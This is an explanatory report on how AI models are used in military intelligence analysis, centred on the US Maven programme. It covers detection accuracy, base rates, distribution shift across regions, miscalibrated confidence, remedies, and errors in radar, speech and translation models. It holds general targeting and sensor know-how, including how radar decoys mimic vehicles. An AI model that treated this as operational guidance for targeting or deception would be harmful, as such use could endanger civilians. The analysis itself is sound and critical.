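# Oversight and Accuracy of AI-Assisted Military Intelligence Analysis Across Regions and Data Sources

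## How AI is used in military intelligence analysis

Military intelligence analysts turn collected data into judgments about what is where, who controls it and what they are doing with it. Satellites, aircraft and drones supply imagery and video, and radar supplies images at night and through cloud. Listening stations supply signals intelligence by intercepting radio and telephone traffic. Analysts also read open sources, such as newspapers and social media posts, and reports from informants and their own troops. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence on all of this material. Computer-vision models find objects in images, language models translate and summarise text, and software platforms put the results on one map.

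Most of the public evidence concerns Maven, a US military programme that began in 2017, and much of the record on it is secret. The Pentagon inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* is complete, but the public can learn little more than that it made one recommendation, which is still open. The available numbers come mostly from officials' speeches, the main contractor, Palantir, and interviews by one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg.

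### From sensor to commander

Suppose an army is looking for missile launchers mounted on trucks. A satellite passes over a stretch of road and records an image, along with the time and place. The image goes to a computer-vision model, a program trained on many labelled pictures. The model draws a box around something at the roadside, labels it "launcher" and adds a confidence score, say 0.87. The labelled box is a detection, an output that marks an object of a given kind at a given place in the data. The detection goes to an analyst only if its score is above a preset threshold. Otherwise, the analyst sees no box and will find the launcher only by looking at the image unaided.

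The US platform Maven Smart System draws a yellow box around an object on a satellite image or live drone video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The analyst then accepts or rejects the system's label for the object.

An accepted detection is only one piece of evidence, since the object may still be a decoy or a lorry carrying pipes. Analysts therefore compare it with other sources, such as a radar image from the night before, an intercepted call or an informant's report. This process, called fusion, leads to a judgment that the picture alone would not support, for example that a certain unit has moved a launcher to this road. The inputs can vary widely. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) lists satellite intelligence on possible targets, readiness reports from friendly units and social media posts about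 unfolding crises among the material on the US platform.

The commander receives the result as a report or as a mark on a shared map. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders once waited hours for new satellite imagery and now see it within minutes with the detections already on it. The US software also handles steps that come after traditional intelligence work. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user selects a detected target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the effect, all in one interface. A mistaken label can therefore pass from detection to strike without anyone moving it between systems, a step at which a second person might once have looked at it.

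### Right and wrong detections

A model can mark a launcher where there is none or miss a real one. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it detects. To calculate either, testers need ground truth, the best independent record of what was really there, which they may struggle to get for territory that an enemy holds. Raising the model's confidence threshold for reporting a detection usually improves precision by removing false alarms, but lowers recall because the model misses more real launchers.

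Precision depends on the base rate as well as the model. The base rate is how common the thing sought is among everything examined. The table uses invented figures for one model that searches 10,000 image tiles in each of two regions. In both regions, it detects nine out of ten launchers and wrongly marks 2% of the empty tiles.

| | Region A: 100 tiles hold a launcher | Region B: 10 tiles hold a launcher |
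|---|---|---|
| Launcher present, model marks it | 90 | 9 |
| Launcher present, model misses it | 10 | 1 |
| No launcher, model marks one | 198 | 200 |
| No launcher, no mark | 9,702 | 9,790 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 31% | 4% |

Nearly one in three of the boxes the model draws in region A contains a launcher, compared with about one in 23 in region B, even though the model is the same. An analyst who learned how far to trust the boxes in region A would trust them far too much in region B. A tester who measured only the share of tiles the model got right would report 98% for both regions, so a single accuracy figure in a press release is of little use.

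The example is also optimistic because it assumes that the model works equally well in both regions. Often it will not, because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to train the model and the data it processes in use. A model trained on desert scenes may be used on images that show forest, snow, or vehicles under netting, or that were taken with another camera or from a lower angle. Recall can then fall while false alarms rise. The confidence scores can also become less reliable. Detections scored at 0.87 may have been right 87% of the time in the old region but only half the time in the new one.

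Ordinary testing does not necessarily catch this. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, a testing set is a part of the data used to check the trained model, and it should represent the whole data set. That is sound practice, but if all the data comes from one region, a good test score is evidence about that region only. GAO also warns of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time. A system can therefore become less reliable even if it stays in the same region, for example when the season changes or the enemy buys different trucks.

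### Maven and Maven Smart System

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Project Maven on 26 April 2017 through the memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). The team's first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State, using algorithms that would detect and classify objects and alert analysts to them. The under secretary of defense for intelligence oversaw the work. An early account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the founding team had six people and that its tools were already in use against Islamic State.

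Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the team, described modest aims in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The models would look for 38 classes of object, he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". But Work's memorandum had directed the team from the start to extend similar technology to other areas of defence intelligence once the drone-video work had succeeded. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book on the programme, Manson reports that Cukor and his backers always meant to use AI for targeting. She also reports that he pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in live wars, arguing that nothing else would improve them or teach people to use them. His argument has some merit,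 because distribution shift is hard to discover in a laboratory, but the people harmed by errors found this way include those living where the drones operate.

Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. Maven is the programme, which includes the computer-vision models. Maven Smart System is the software platform that Palantir built, which takes in those models' detections along with many other feeds. Breaking Defense similarly distinguishes "NGA Maven", an imagery tool, from Maven Smart System, a package for analysing all sources. (NGA is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces US intelligence from imagery and location data.) Officials and journalists often use "Maven" for both, a lasting confusion that makes it hard to tell whether a statistic describes the models or the platform.

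The platform has since added large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, told Manson that these models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. The platform was using Anthropic's Claude for this when the company and the Pentagon fell out in 2026. The Pentagon has since reached agreements with other suppliers, though CSIS said it was unclear which of their models, if any, would become available on the platform. Officials put the volume of reading at about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

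In 2022 the Biden administration began to divide responsibility for the programme. NGA took the imagery work, formally in January 2023, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the platform's administration and oversight to move from NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office. He also directed that Maven Smart System become a program of record, a permanent line in the defence budget, by the end of September. Reporters obtained a copy of his memo, and DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) gives the fullest account. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and decision-makers.) The Pentagon declined to comment to DefenseScoop on the handover, citing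 operations security.

According to Bloomberg (2026), the memo describes formal status as a way to get rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability for performance. Both were still future benefits in the programme's ninth year, which suggests that neither was complete, although most details of existing tests are secret.

Meanwhile, use of the platform spread. Palantir's May 2024 contract, worth up to $480 million, initially covered five combatant commands (US headquarters each responsible for one region or function): Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation Command. By Manson's account, Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources that year. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was using the platform by March 2026. In October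 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including reserves, on any applicable network. Its earlier licence had covered only specific units on a single secret network.

User numbers rose just as fast, about fivefold in sixteen months, but this is a rough estimate because the published figures do not count quite the same thing. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), then NGA's director, gave 20,000 active users in May 2025, counting people who reached NGA Maven through more than 35 tools. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September.

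NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase took six months from the stated requirement, one of the fastest in NATO's history, according to the buying agency's announcement, NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). By June 2026 the system had met all the command's technical requirements, and NATO's security board separately cleared it for the alliance's classified network. The American colonel in charge, Arnel David, said this allowed its use for "everything, including exercises, missions, and activities", as quoted in the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). This kind of security clearance concerns the protection of secrets and is not evidence of how often a model correctly identifies,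 for example, a vehicle in northern Norway.

### More data than analysts can view

Military forces want AI systems because the forces collect far more data than people can review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some American drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the amount of such data could triple over five to ten years. In AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, David said of NATO, "We’re drowning with data". Cukor recalled that before these tools, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

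AI appears to save labour. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines the work of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps with Maven. In exercises, the corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that language models had raised it to five thousand. According to Stanley, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran.

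All of these measure speed and volume. Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds. If one target in a hundred were mistaken, the old pace would produce at most one mistake a day and the new pace fifty, so a force that speeds up this much needs a lower error rate to avoid making more mistakes. NGA lists accuracy equal to or better than human performance among the goals Maven has helped with, but gives no figures. Whitworth told his audience that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then said the best yardstick for the year was "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models produce outputs.

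When a force extends such a system to another region or kind of data, it has to decide which regions, sensors and tasks the system is approved for. It also has to find out how often the system errs there, which a score from somewhere else cannot establish. Someone has to check the outputs and have enough time to do it. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, but Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the pace is eroding the ability to verify the information behind it. The force also has to settle who is accountable for a wrong detection that has passed through a developer, an agency, an analyst and a commander.

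## Moving an image-recognition model to a new region

Distribution shift makes a model that works well in one region less reliable in another because the model can learn to depend on features of the places in its training images. During training, developers run the model on many labelled images and adjust it until the boxes it draws match the labels. This reinforces any visual pattern that tends to accompany a launcher in those images, whether the pattern belongs to the launcher or to the place. If most of the launchers stood on pale sand with hard shadows beside them, the model may come to depend on the contrast and the shadow. It may then be less reliable at detecting a launcher on a wet forest track under cloud, where both are missing.

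Several things tend to change at once when a model moves to a new region. Snow or haze obscures a vehicle's outline. Towns have different roofs and street widths, and the model can mistake a type of water tank absent from its training images for a truck. A different army uses different vehicles. The camera angle may also change, and a low camera records the wheels and the side of a missile tube, while an overhead one records little more than a long rectangle. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, add road networks, lighting and image resolution as other differences. Camouflage is a special case because an enemy can adapt it, and soldiers who learn what a model detects have good reason to make their launchers look like something else.

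### New scenes and new proportions of scenes

A model's average can also fall when nothing looks unfamiliar, simply because the scenes it handles badly have become more common. The average recall in a region is

average recall = (share of launchers in scene 1 × recall in scene 1) + (share in scene 2 × recall in scene 2) + …

and so on for every type of scene, with the shares adding up to 100%. They are shares of the real launchers, which may differ from shares of the land, since an army can hide most of its launchers in a few towns. Take an invented model whose recall is 90% in desert, 80% in towns and 40% in snow.

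| Scene | Recall | Share of launchers, old region | Found per 100 launchers | Share of launchers, new region | Found per 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 90% | 70% | 63 | 10% | 9 |
| Towns | 80% | 25% | 20 | 30% | 24 |
| Snow | 40% | 5% | 2 | 60% | 24 |
| All scenes | | 100% | 85 | 100% | 57 |

Average recall drops from 85% to 57%, even though the model and the appearance of the scenes haven't changed. The model now misses 43 of every 100 launchers, up from 15.

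Now suppose that the new region's towns also look different, with narrow lanes and tin roofs, and that recall there is 60% instead of 80%. Towns hold 30% of the launchers, so average recall falls another six points, to 51%. An armed force that knew only the 85% figure could not have predicted either drop, but one that kept separate test scores for each type of scene could have predicted the 57% from a rough idea of where the launchers would be. To predict the 51%, it would also have needed labelled images of the new region's towns.

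The two effects are hard to separate in practice. A region where snow is rare supplies few snow images for training, which is a likely reason for the poor recall in snow.

### Somalia, 2017

Maven's first deployment was a move to a new region. The team trained its models on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, and people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, according to Allen (2017). In December 2017 the team deployed the models to a place that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, described as having more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that had not appeared in some of the videos (Government Executive, *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists*, 2017). A few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. After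 just over a week and several updates, the figure was about 80%.

Accounts of the trial disagree on where it took place and how long the six updates took. Government Executive reported an undisclosed location in the Middle East and six updates in about eight days. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the team's deputy chief, told a conference in May 2018 that the first algorithm had gone to Africa Command and that staff had retrained it six times in five days, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) names the country as Somalia. Somalia fits better than the Middle East with Shanahan's remark that the site differed from the region in the training video.

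Floyd also described how the retraining worked. If the model labels a palm tree as a person, for example, the analyst presses an on-screen button marked "train AI", and the software saves the video frames just before and after that moment. The frames leave the war zone for a labelling team, which corrects the labels. The developer then retrains the model on the corrected frames, and the team sends the new version back to the field. Floyd said the team had expected this to take a long time but managed it in about a day or less.

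This was a quick and sensible response to distribution shift, but it relies on an analyst noticing the model's mistakes. A box drawn around a palm tree is easy to see, but a person the model missed enters the retraining data only if the analyst spots them unaided. Retraining therefore probably reduces false alarms faster than misses. The rise from 60% to 80% also came at the site that supplied the corrections, so it is weak evidence of how the model would perform at the next site. Floyd expected as much, and told the conference that the programme would have "tailored algorithms for different geographic regions" and that operators would choose one for each mission. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* quotes him describing the approach as giving an airman an "80 percent capability" that the team knows it will retrain from the first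 day.

Manson's account of the same deployment, as Kraus relates it, is less flattering. The special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it with a contractor's help. During one live raid, a model spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, adds that the early models labelled clouds as flying school buses and, a year later in Afghanistan, mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

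The officials' 80% and Manson's "more than half" may both be right. Nobody has published what either figure measured, and if real objects were rare in the footage, a model with good recall could still have had low precision.

### The 18th Airborne Corps and Ukraine

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven on satellite images in late 2020. The algorithm's first task was an easy one, finding an inflatable tank in the open at the corps' own base in North Carolina, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The best-known accuracy figures for Maven, published by Bloomberg in 2024, also come from work with this corps. According to the summary in the newsletter article *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the model identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and the corps' human analysts 84% of the time. The model's rate fell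 below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times, which attributes the figures to Pentagon data in the Bloomberg report.

If these are recall figures, the model missed 40 of every 100 objects and the analysts missed 16. The summaries do not give the number of images, the kinds of object or the false alarms, so it is hard to say more. The human score is still valuable. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the Maven team had struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, since the software was meant to search areas too large for people to cover and pass what it found to a person for checking. That defence is reasonable for a model with many false alarms, but weaker for one that misses objects.

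*Point, click, destroy* reports that image-recognition models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson put the Philippine figure at 30% or lower.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent people to Europe to help run a targeting cell. Manson told The Wire China that the models could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so analysts could not use them to assess strike damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Models trained in the Philippines failed along with those trained in the desert, so training in a second region had not made the models generalise.

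To fix this, the Americans repeated the Somali loop on a larger scale. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) recounts how they collected new satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers retrain the models overnight. Scores began to recover, though Manson stresses that this took time. By May the corps was frequently passing the Ukrainians "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid the word "target". According to Kraus, it shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

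Those counts show that the system had become useful to the people running it, but they do not measure the model's accuracy, because people checked its detections before the list went to Ukraine. *Point, click, destroy* reports that, long after the deployment, the model still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of an area 20 kilometres by 20 would produce 4,000 false detections.

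These figures all describe models from 2017 to about 2024, which the developers have retrained many times since. CSIS wrote in 2026 that the platform's performance had by all accounts improved dramatically since the corps' exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gave no accuracy figures. The only public figures are therefore the older, poor ones.

### Wrong with high confidence

In an Air Force test, an AI model's confidence scores no longer matched its accuracy once conditions changed. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in remarks that Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) relayed in its 13 December news digest. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives the fullest account.

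An experimental Air Force target-recognition program performed well on data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", Simpson said, when it received data from a different sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, yet its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data and did not think the result was a reason to give up on such systems.

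Later retellings simplify Simpson's account. Air Force Times describes the 25% as a score "in real conditions", but Simpson, an officer, was giving a spoken summary of a single test. The 90% was the program's confidence, not an earlier success rate, and he gave no figure for how well it had performed before the change. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change caused the poor result.

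Still, the mechanism is plausible, because a confidence score reflects how closely an image resembles patterns from training and does not show whether the training data included such conditions. An analyst who hid every detection scored below 80% would still have seen these wrong ones. Calibration, which checks scores against results, has to be repeated for each region and sensor.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that such failures occur when training data contains too many images from one angle and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can fill such gaps by filming more pedestrians, but an air force cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side.

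### Public experiments with satellite and aerial images

Civilian researchers have studied the same problem with published data and methods, though mostly on buildings and crops. They usually start with *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, which are shared data sets with fixed training and test portions. In its satellite benchmark, a model sorts images into 62 kinds of building and land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The model is trained on images taken before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. Its score is its lowest accuracy across five world regions, so a model cannot score well by doing well only in the Americas.

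Models generally perform worst on images from Africa, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Africa has fewer training images than any region except Oceania. This suggests that scarce data contributes to the poor performance but doesn't fully explain it, since Oceania has even less data and does not come last. *OT on the Map* (2026) compares countries instead of continents, because conditions vary so much within each continent. To have enough data, it keeps only the 25 countries or regions with the most training images, which is understandable but leaves out the places with the least data, where a model is most likely to fail.

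Another part of *WILDS* is closer to the military task because the model has to find many small objects against a cluttered background. It draws boxes around ears of wheat in overhead photographs. The researchers trained it on fields in five European countries. Its accuracy was 77% on new photographs from the same sites and 51% on fields in Australia and North America.

That 26-point gap could have arisen because the new fields were unfamiliar to the model or because they were harder, for example because the wheat grows more densely. To separate these causes, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of images but replaced some of the European ones with photographs from the test sites. They then compared the two models on the remaining photographs from those sites. The model trained with local images scored 63% and the one without scored 50%. So about half of the original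 gap came from unfamiliarity, and local images could close that half. The rest was presumably because the fields were harder.

The averages also hide large differences between sites. At Saskatoon in Canada, the European model scored 77%, against 78% for the one with local images. In one set of photographs from Maricopa in Arizona, it scored 18%, against 49% with local images. The researchers could not say which factors caused most of the drop. An armed force that tested its model at a site like Saskatoon and then approved it for all of North America would greatly overestimate its accuracy at a site like Maricopa.

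Since 2021, much of the hope for models that work in new regions has rested on Earth-observation foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of satellite data and then adapt to a task with a modest number of labels. If a model has already processed images of most of the planet, no region should be entirely new to it. *GeoBS* (2025) found some support for this: the performance of foundation models was less uneven across locations than that of models built for a single task. It also found that one foundation model, CROMA, was more accurate than another, SatMAE, in almost every comparison but much more uneven from place to place, which a buyer who looked only at average accuracy would miss.

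In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications*, Shang, Das and Eldawy (2026) ran a stricter test. They adapted each of three foundation models to a farming district in a US state, then tested it on a different district of the same state, where it had to mark the land whose crop or cover had changed between 2023 and 2024. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100 and is high only if both are high.

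| Model | Minnesota | Iowa | North Carolina | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralGPT | 86 | 68 | 49 | 19 |
| Prithvi | 83 | 55 | 54 | 24 |
| SatMAE | 68 | 41 | 56 | 27 |

All three models did best in Minnesota and worst in California, and the model with the highest score in Minnesota had the lowest in California. Shang and colleagues conclude that geography matters as much as the design of the model. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because they ran each model only once and had no equivalent of the wheat experiment's second model to separate unfamiliar land from difficult land. The base rate of change probably affected the scores too. F1 tends to be lower when the thing sought is rare, and change is common in Minnesota, where many farmers alternate corn and soybeans, but less so in California, where orchards stay in place for years.

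Their results on naming crops are more troubling for anyone looking for unusual objects. Two of the models, tested in all four states, never recognised winter wheat and almost never recognised sorghum, both minority crops. Common, easy categories such as water hid this in the averages. In California, SpectralGPT scored 24 out of 100 across all categories but only 7 on crops. Missile launchers are also rare, so an average score could easily hide a model's failure to recognise them.

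Bigger models have not solved the problem. *BELDE* (2026), a study of land-cover maps, found that every family of models it tested got worse when moved from Europe to other continents. Larger models based on the transformer, the design behind most current AI, varied more from one run to the next. The model that performs best in one region may also not be the best in another. When *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (2026) tested models that predict commuting from satellite images, their ranking reversed when they were applied to the UK without local census data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) kept the same scenes and sensors and simulated only worse air or a degraded sensor, yet the ranking of models still shifted substantially under most of the conditions. A ministry that chooses a supplier by testing models on images from one region may therefore not get the best model for a war in another.

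### Remedies and what they cost

The surest remedy is to collect and label images from the new region. In the wheat experiment, this raised accuracy by 14 points without increasing the total number of training images. The main expense is human labour. Training one Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The military first tried to get the labelling done cheaply. Floyd praised the airmen who labelled images while they waited for their security clearances, but Manson told The Wire China that the volunteers were inconsistent and that some, fed up, scrawled expletives on the pictures. NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. However, money does not solve the problem of getting access to images from the region, and the ones that improved the models in Ukraine showed an invasion already under way.

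Developers usually fine-tune an existing model, continuing its training on a smaller set of local images, rather than train a new one from scratch. The Maven team did this within days in Somalia and overnight in 2022. Fine-tuning is fast, but the improvement may not extend far beyond the area where the images were taken. The models that did so badly in California had been fine-tuned on farmland around Rio Vista and failed around Bakersfield, in the same state. A commander who hears that a model "has been retrained for Ukraine" should ask which part of Ukraine and which season the training images came from.

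A cheaper approach is to adapt a model with unlabelled images from the new region, which satellites supply in large numbers. Fang and colleagues, including researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, tested several such methods on vehicle detectors applied to images of Utah. The detectors had been trained on either aerial photographs of New Zealand or a public image collection. In nine of ten comparisons, the adapted detector did worse than the same type of detector without adaptation. General-purpose detectors, which search for anything a user names in words, did worse still, scoring below 18 out of 100. Those tested are at least two years old, and current ones may well be better.

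The team's own solution was synthetic data. They adapted an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to aerial photographs of New Zealand and Utah, then used it to produce artificial pictures of Utah with cars in them. They took the labels from the generator's internal maps of where it had placed "car" in each picture. People only had to mark whether each real Utah image contained a vehicle, which is much quicker than drawing boxes around vehicles. The team measured average precision, which summarises how precise a detector remains as it finds more of the real objects. Four detectors trained on New Zealand images scored between 53 and 63 in Utah without the synthetic data and between 69 and 75 with it. Individual detectors gained between 6 and 16 points.

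The method has limits that matter for military use. It covers only small vehicles, in tiles just 14 metres across, and it has difficulty with objects that stand close together, as vehicles in a convoy often do. It also needs real images of the new region and of the object itself. Images of cars in Utah are easy to obtain, but an enemy's new launcher may appear in only a handful of blurred images, and a generator trained on those will reproduce any inaccuracies in them.

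Synthetic images may be more useful for deciding which real images to collect. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) tested nine trained detectors on artificial scenes of many types to find where each did worst. Adding real images of those scene types, such as industrial areas or desert, to the training data improved eight of the nine detectors, by up to 13%. This method suits the case in which the proportions of scenes change, because it directs the labelling budget to the scenes that lower average performance.

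The last option is to keep a separate model for each region, as Floyd proposed in 2018, so that each can specialize. But every model needs its own images, labels and tests, and each time one is retrained, it may be unclear whether an earlier approval still covers it. Someone also has to choose the right model, and that choice can change within a week as a region goes from mud to snow. The number of models can also become too large to manage. In 2021 and 2022, the Americans had to cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

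None of these remedies works quickly if image collection begins only when the fighting does. The US has therefore been collecting pictures of Chinese ships since 2023 to prepare for a possible war over Taiwan. By 2025 it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognised a Chinese destroyer. According to Manson, accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data. Some of the models run on video from vessels with a single camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can disrupt the tracking.

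## Adding radar, speech, text and language models

When cloud or sea spray blocks a camera's view, analysts can turn to radar, intercepted calls or the local press. The image models described in the previous section cannot process any of these. Each kind of data needs its own model, and an image model's accuracy on photographs does not show how often the other models err or what kinds of errors they make. One targeting decision may draw on drone video, two kinds of radar, signals intelligence and documents, according to CSIS, and Maven Smart System shows them on a single map. An analyst can easily treat the marks on that map as equally reliable even though their error rates are very different.

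### Radar images

A photograph records reflected light, while synthetic aperture radar, a type of imaging radar carried on satellites, sends out microwave pulses as it moves and combines the echoes from many positions into one picture. Brightness depends on the shape, roughness and wetness of a surface, not its colour. A smooth road reflects the pulse away from the satellite and looks black. Metal plates that meet at right angles reflect it straight back and appear as a bright spot, so a cheap metal corner can imitate a vehicle. A real truck appears as a handful of bright points, and their pattern can change when the viewing angle shifts by a few degrees.

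Radar images produce detections, as photographs do, but the typical errors are different. Interference between echoes covers the image with grain, called speckle, which can hide a small object or resemble one. Tall buildings appear to lean towards the satellite and can cover a vehicle parked in front of them, while the ground behind them returns no echo.

Moving objects show up in the wrong place. The radar works out where an object lies along the satellite's path from small changes in the frequency of its echo, and the object's own motion also changes that frequency. The displacement is roughly

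displacement = distance to the object × the object's speed towards or away from the satellite ÷ the satellite's speed

A truck approaching a radar satellite at 5 metres a second (18 kilometres an hour) appears in the image about 500 metres from its true position if the satellite is 750 kilometres away and travelling at 7.5 kilometres a second. An analyst who lays that detection over a road map may see the truck in a field or on the wrong road.

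Labelled radar images are also scarce. Almost anyone can mark a truck in a photograph, but a labeller may not recognise one on radar without a photograph of the same spot from about the same time. Developers can fill the gap with simulated echoes calculated from three-dimensional models of vehicles. The models tend to leave out the mud, netting and open hatches that alter a real echo, so the simulation introduces its own distribution shift. The threshold chosen for photographs does not carry over to radar either.

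### Intercepted speech

A speech-recognition model takes in a recording and produces text, usually with times attached. Another model may first identify the language and mark who speaks when, and a mistake at that step can send the call to the wrong transcription model. Testers usually report the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

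Word error rate treats all words as equally important, which suits dictation better than intelligence work. If a caller says "do not move the truck before dawn" and the transcript reads "do now move the truck before dawn", only one word in seven is wrong, a rate of 14%, but the order's meaning is reversed. A transcript that omits six hesitations from a 40-word call has a slightly higher error rate, 15%, even though no important information is lost.

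Modest differences in word error rate have large effects on whole messages. If errors fell independently, a 20-word message would come through intact 36% of the time at an error rate of 5%, 12% at 10% and 1% at 20%. Real errors cluster around noise and unfamiliar words, so more messages come through intact than these figures suggest, but the damaged ones contain more errors. Unfamiliar words include the names of people, villages and weapons, which analysts are most likely to search for.

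Arabic shows why dialect matters. Broadcasters and officials use Modern Standard Arabic, as does most formal writing. On the telephone, people speak Moroccan, Gulf, Levantine or another dialect, and a Moroccan and an Iraqi may struggle to understand each other. A model trained mostly on news broadcasts can therefore do well on other broadcasts and badly on intercepted calls from the same country. The dialects also lack a settled spelling, so two careful transcribers can write the same sentence differently. The word error rate then counts a correct transcript as partly wrong, so testers have to agree on spelling rules before comparing dialects.

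Ukrainian presents another difficulty because many speakers switch between Ukrainian and Russian, sometimes within a sentence. A system that assigns one language to each recording will get part of this speech wrong. The channel also matters because ordinary telephone lines remove the high frequencies that help distinguish "s" from "f", and military radio traffic contains static, engine noise and code words. A force therefore needs a separate score for each combination of dialect and channel it listens to, just as it needs one for each type of scene in satellite images.

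Some models also add sentences that nobody spoke. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its model for transcribing and translating speech in many languages including Arabic, can do this, and that the additions have included racial commentary and violent rhetoric. Models of this type produce text by predicting likely next words, so a stretch of silence or static can yield a fluent sentence. An invented sentence looks like the others in a transcript, so an analyst can discover it only by going back to the recording. This makes it harder to catch than a box drawn around empty sand in an image, which the analyst can see is empty.

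### Machine translation and the Israeli cases

A translation model learns from texts that exist in two languages. Governments, news agencies and international bodies produce many of these, so the model learns formal language best. Such texts are rarer for spoken dialects, and for many African languages a large part of the available text is religious. Some systems also translate between two less common languages through English, so an ambiguous word can be mistranslated at either step. Any error in the transcript also carries over into the translation. If 90% of calls have a usable transcript and the model translates 90% of those correctly, 81% of all calls are translated correctly.

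Everyday words that also have a military meaning are especially dangerous to mistranslate. In Arabic, the same word can mean "payment" or the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade launcher. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that a machine translation had once used the wrong meaning and that the person verifying it had at first missed the error. The officer happened to be there and caught it. Otherwise, he said, people talking about payments could have ended up on target lists.

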